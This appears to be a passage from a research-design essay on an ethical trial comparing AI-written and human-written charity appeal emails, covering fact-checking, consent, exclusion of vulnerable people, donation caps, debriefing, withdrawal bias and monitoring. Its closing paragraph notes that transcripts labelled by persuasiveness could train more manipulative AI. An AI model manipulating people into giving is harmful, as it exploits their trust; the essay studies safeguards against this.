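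Detecting a difference of 1.5 points, about what Caffier and colleagues found between posts by AI and by trained writers, would take four times as many people. The canvasser study used a £1 bonus, so researchers offering larger sums should check the standard deviation in a pilot.

Both kinds of writer would work from the same fact sheet and would not invent deadlines or children. Someone who doesn't know who wrote each email would check every claim before it is sent. The researchers can't leave this check to the participants, because in the canvasser paper's opinion experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Using at least 20 emails from each kind of writer would prevent one unusually good email from deciding the result.

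People would learn from the consent form that they will receive an email, that it may ask them to give some of their earnings to charity, that an AI may have written it, and that they can keep all their money. The form would omit the email's date, the comparison between writers, and each person's group.

American rules require extra safeguards for participants who may be vulnerable to undue influence, including economically disadvantaged people. This protocol would go further and exclude anyone who reports money trouble, a recent bereavement or difficulty controlling their spending, but would still pay them for the survey. The trial would therefore not measure how AI appeals affect the people they might harm most.

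Participants could give no more than £5, and could not set up a regular payment or enter card details. With that cap, a difference of 3 percentage points in the share of people who donate would be worth at most 15p per person. The charity would receive the money but no names, so it could not press participants for more. The cap would hide any difference between appeals in how much people would give above £5.

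A week after emailing each person, the researchers would tell them which version they received, who wrote it and what the consent form left out. Donors would then have 14 days to take back their gift with one click, and the charity would get the money only after that. The main analysis would use gifts made before the debriefing, with refunds as a second outcome. If people took back a far larger share of the money they gave in response to the unlabelled AI appeal than to the other versions, much of that appeal's success would have depended on people not knowing who wrote it.

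Participants could also have their data deleted without losing their pay. This is fair to them but can distort the result. For example, in two groups of 1,000, 240 people might give after the AI appeal and 200 after the human one, a gap of 4 points. If 20 donors in the AI group withdraw because they are angry about the concealment, 220 donors remain among 980 people, or 22.4%, and the gap shrinks to 2.4 points. The researchers should therefore record how many people withdraw from each group, without keeping their data. They could then report that between 22% and 24% gave after the AI appeal, depending on how many of the missing 20 were donors.

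An independent monitor would pause any group in which more than ten of the first 500 people report distress. If the true rate were 1%, this limit would pause a group by chance about once in 75 trials, and if it were 4%, the limit would pause the group 99% of the time. Any email found to contain a false claim would be withdrawn immediately. The monitor would not stop the trial early because one appeal was ahead, since doing so would exaggerate the winner's lead, as it probably did in Upworthy's tests.

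The researchers would also have to decide what to publish. American ethics boards are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study, so it is not their job to judge whether the results could help somebody build a more manipulative AI. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow the transcripts from the canvasser study to be shared, partly because transcripts labelled with how persuasive they were could be used to train such systems. The danger seems small for short, fact-checked fundraising emails, and publishing every email with its results would be a first step towards the public archive of fundraising tests that researchers lack.
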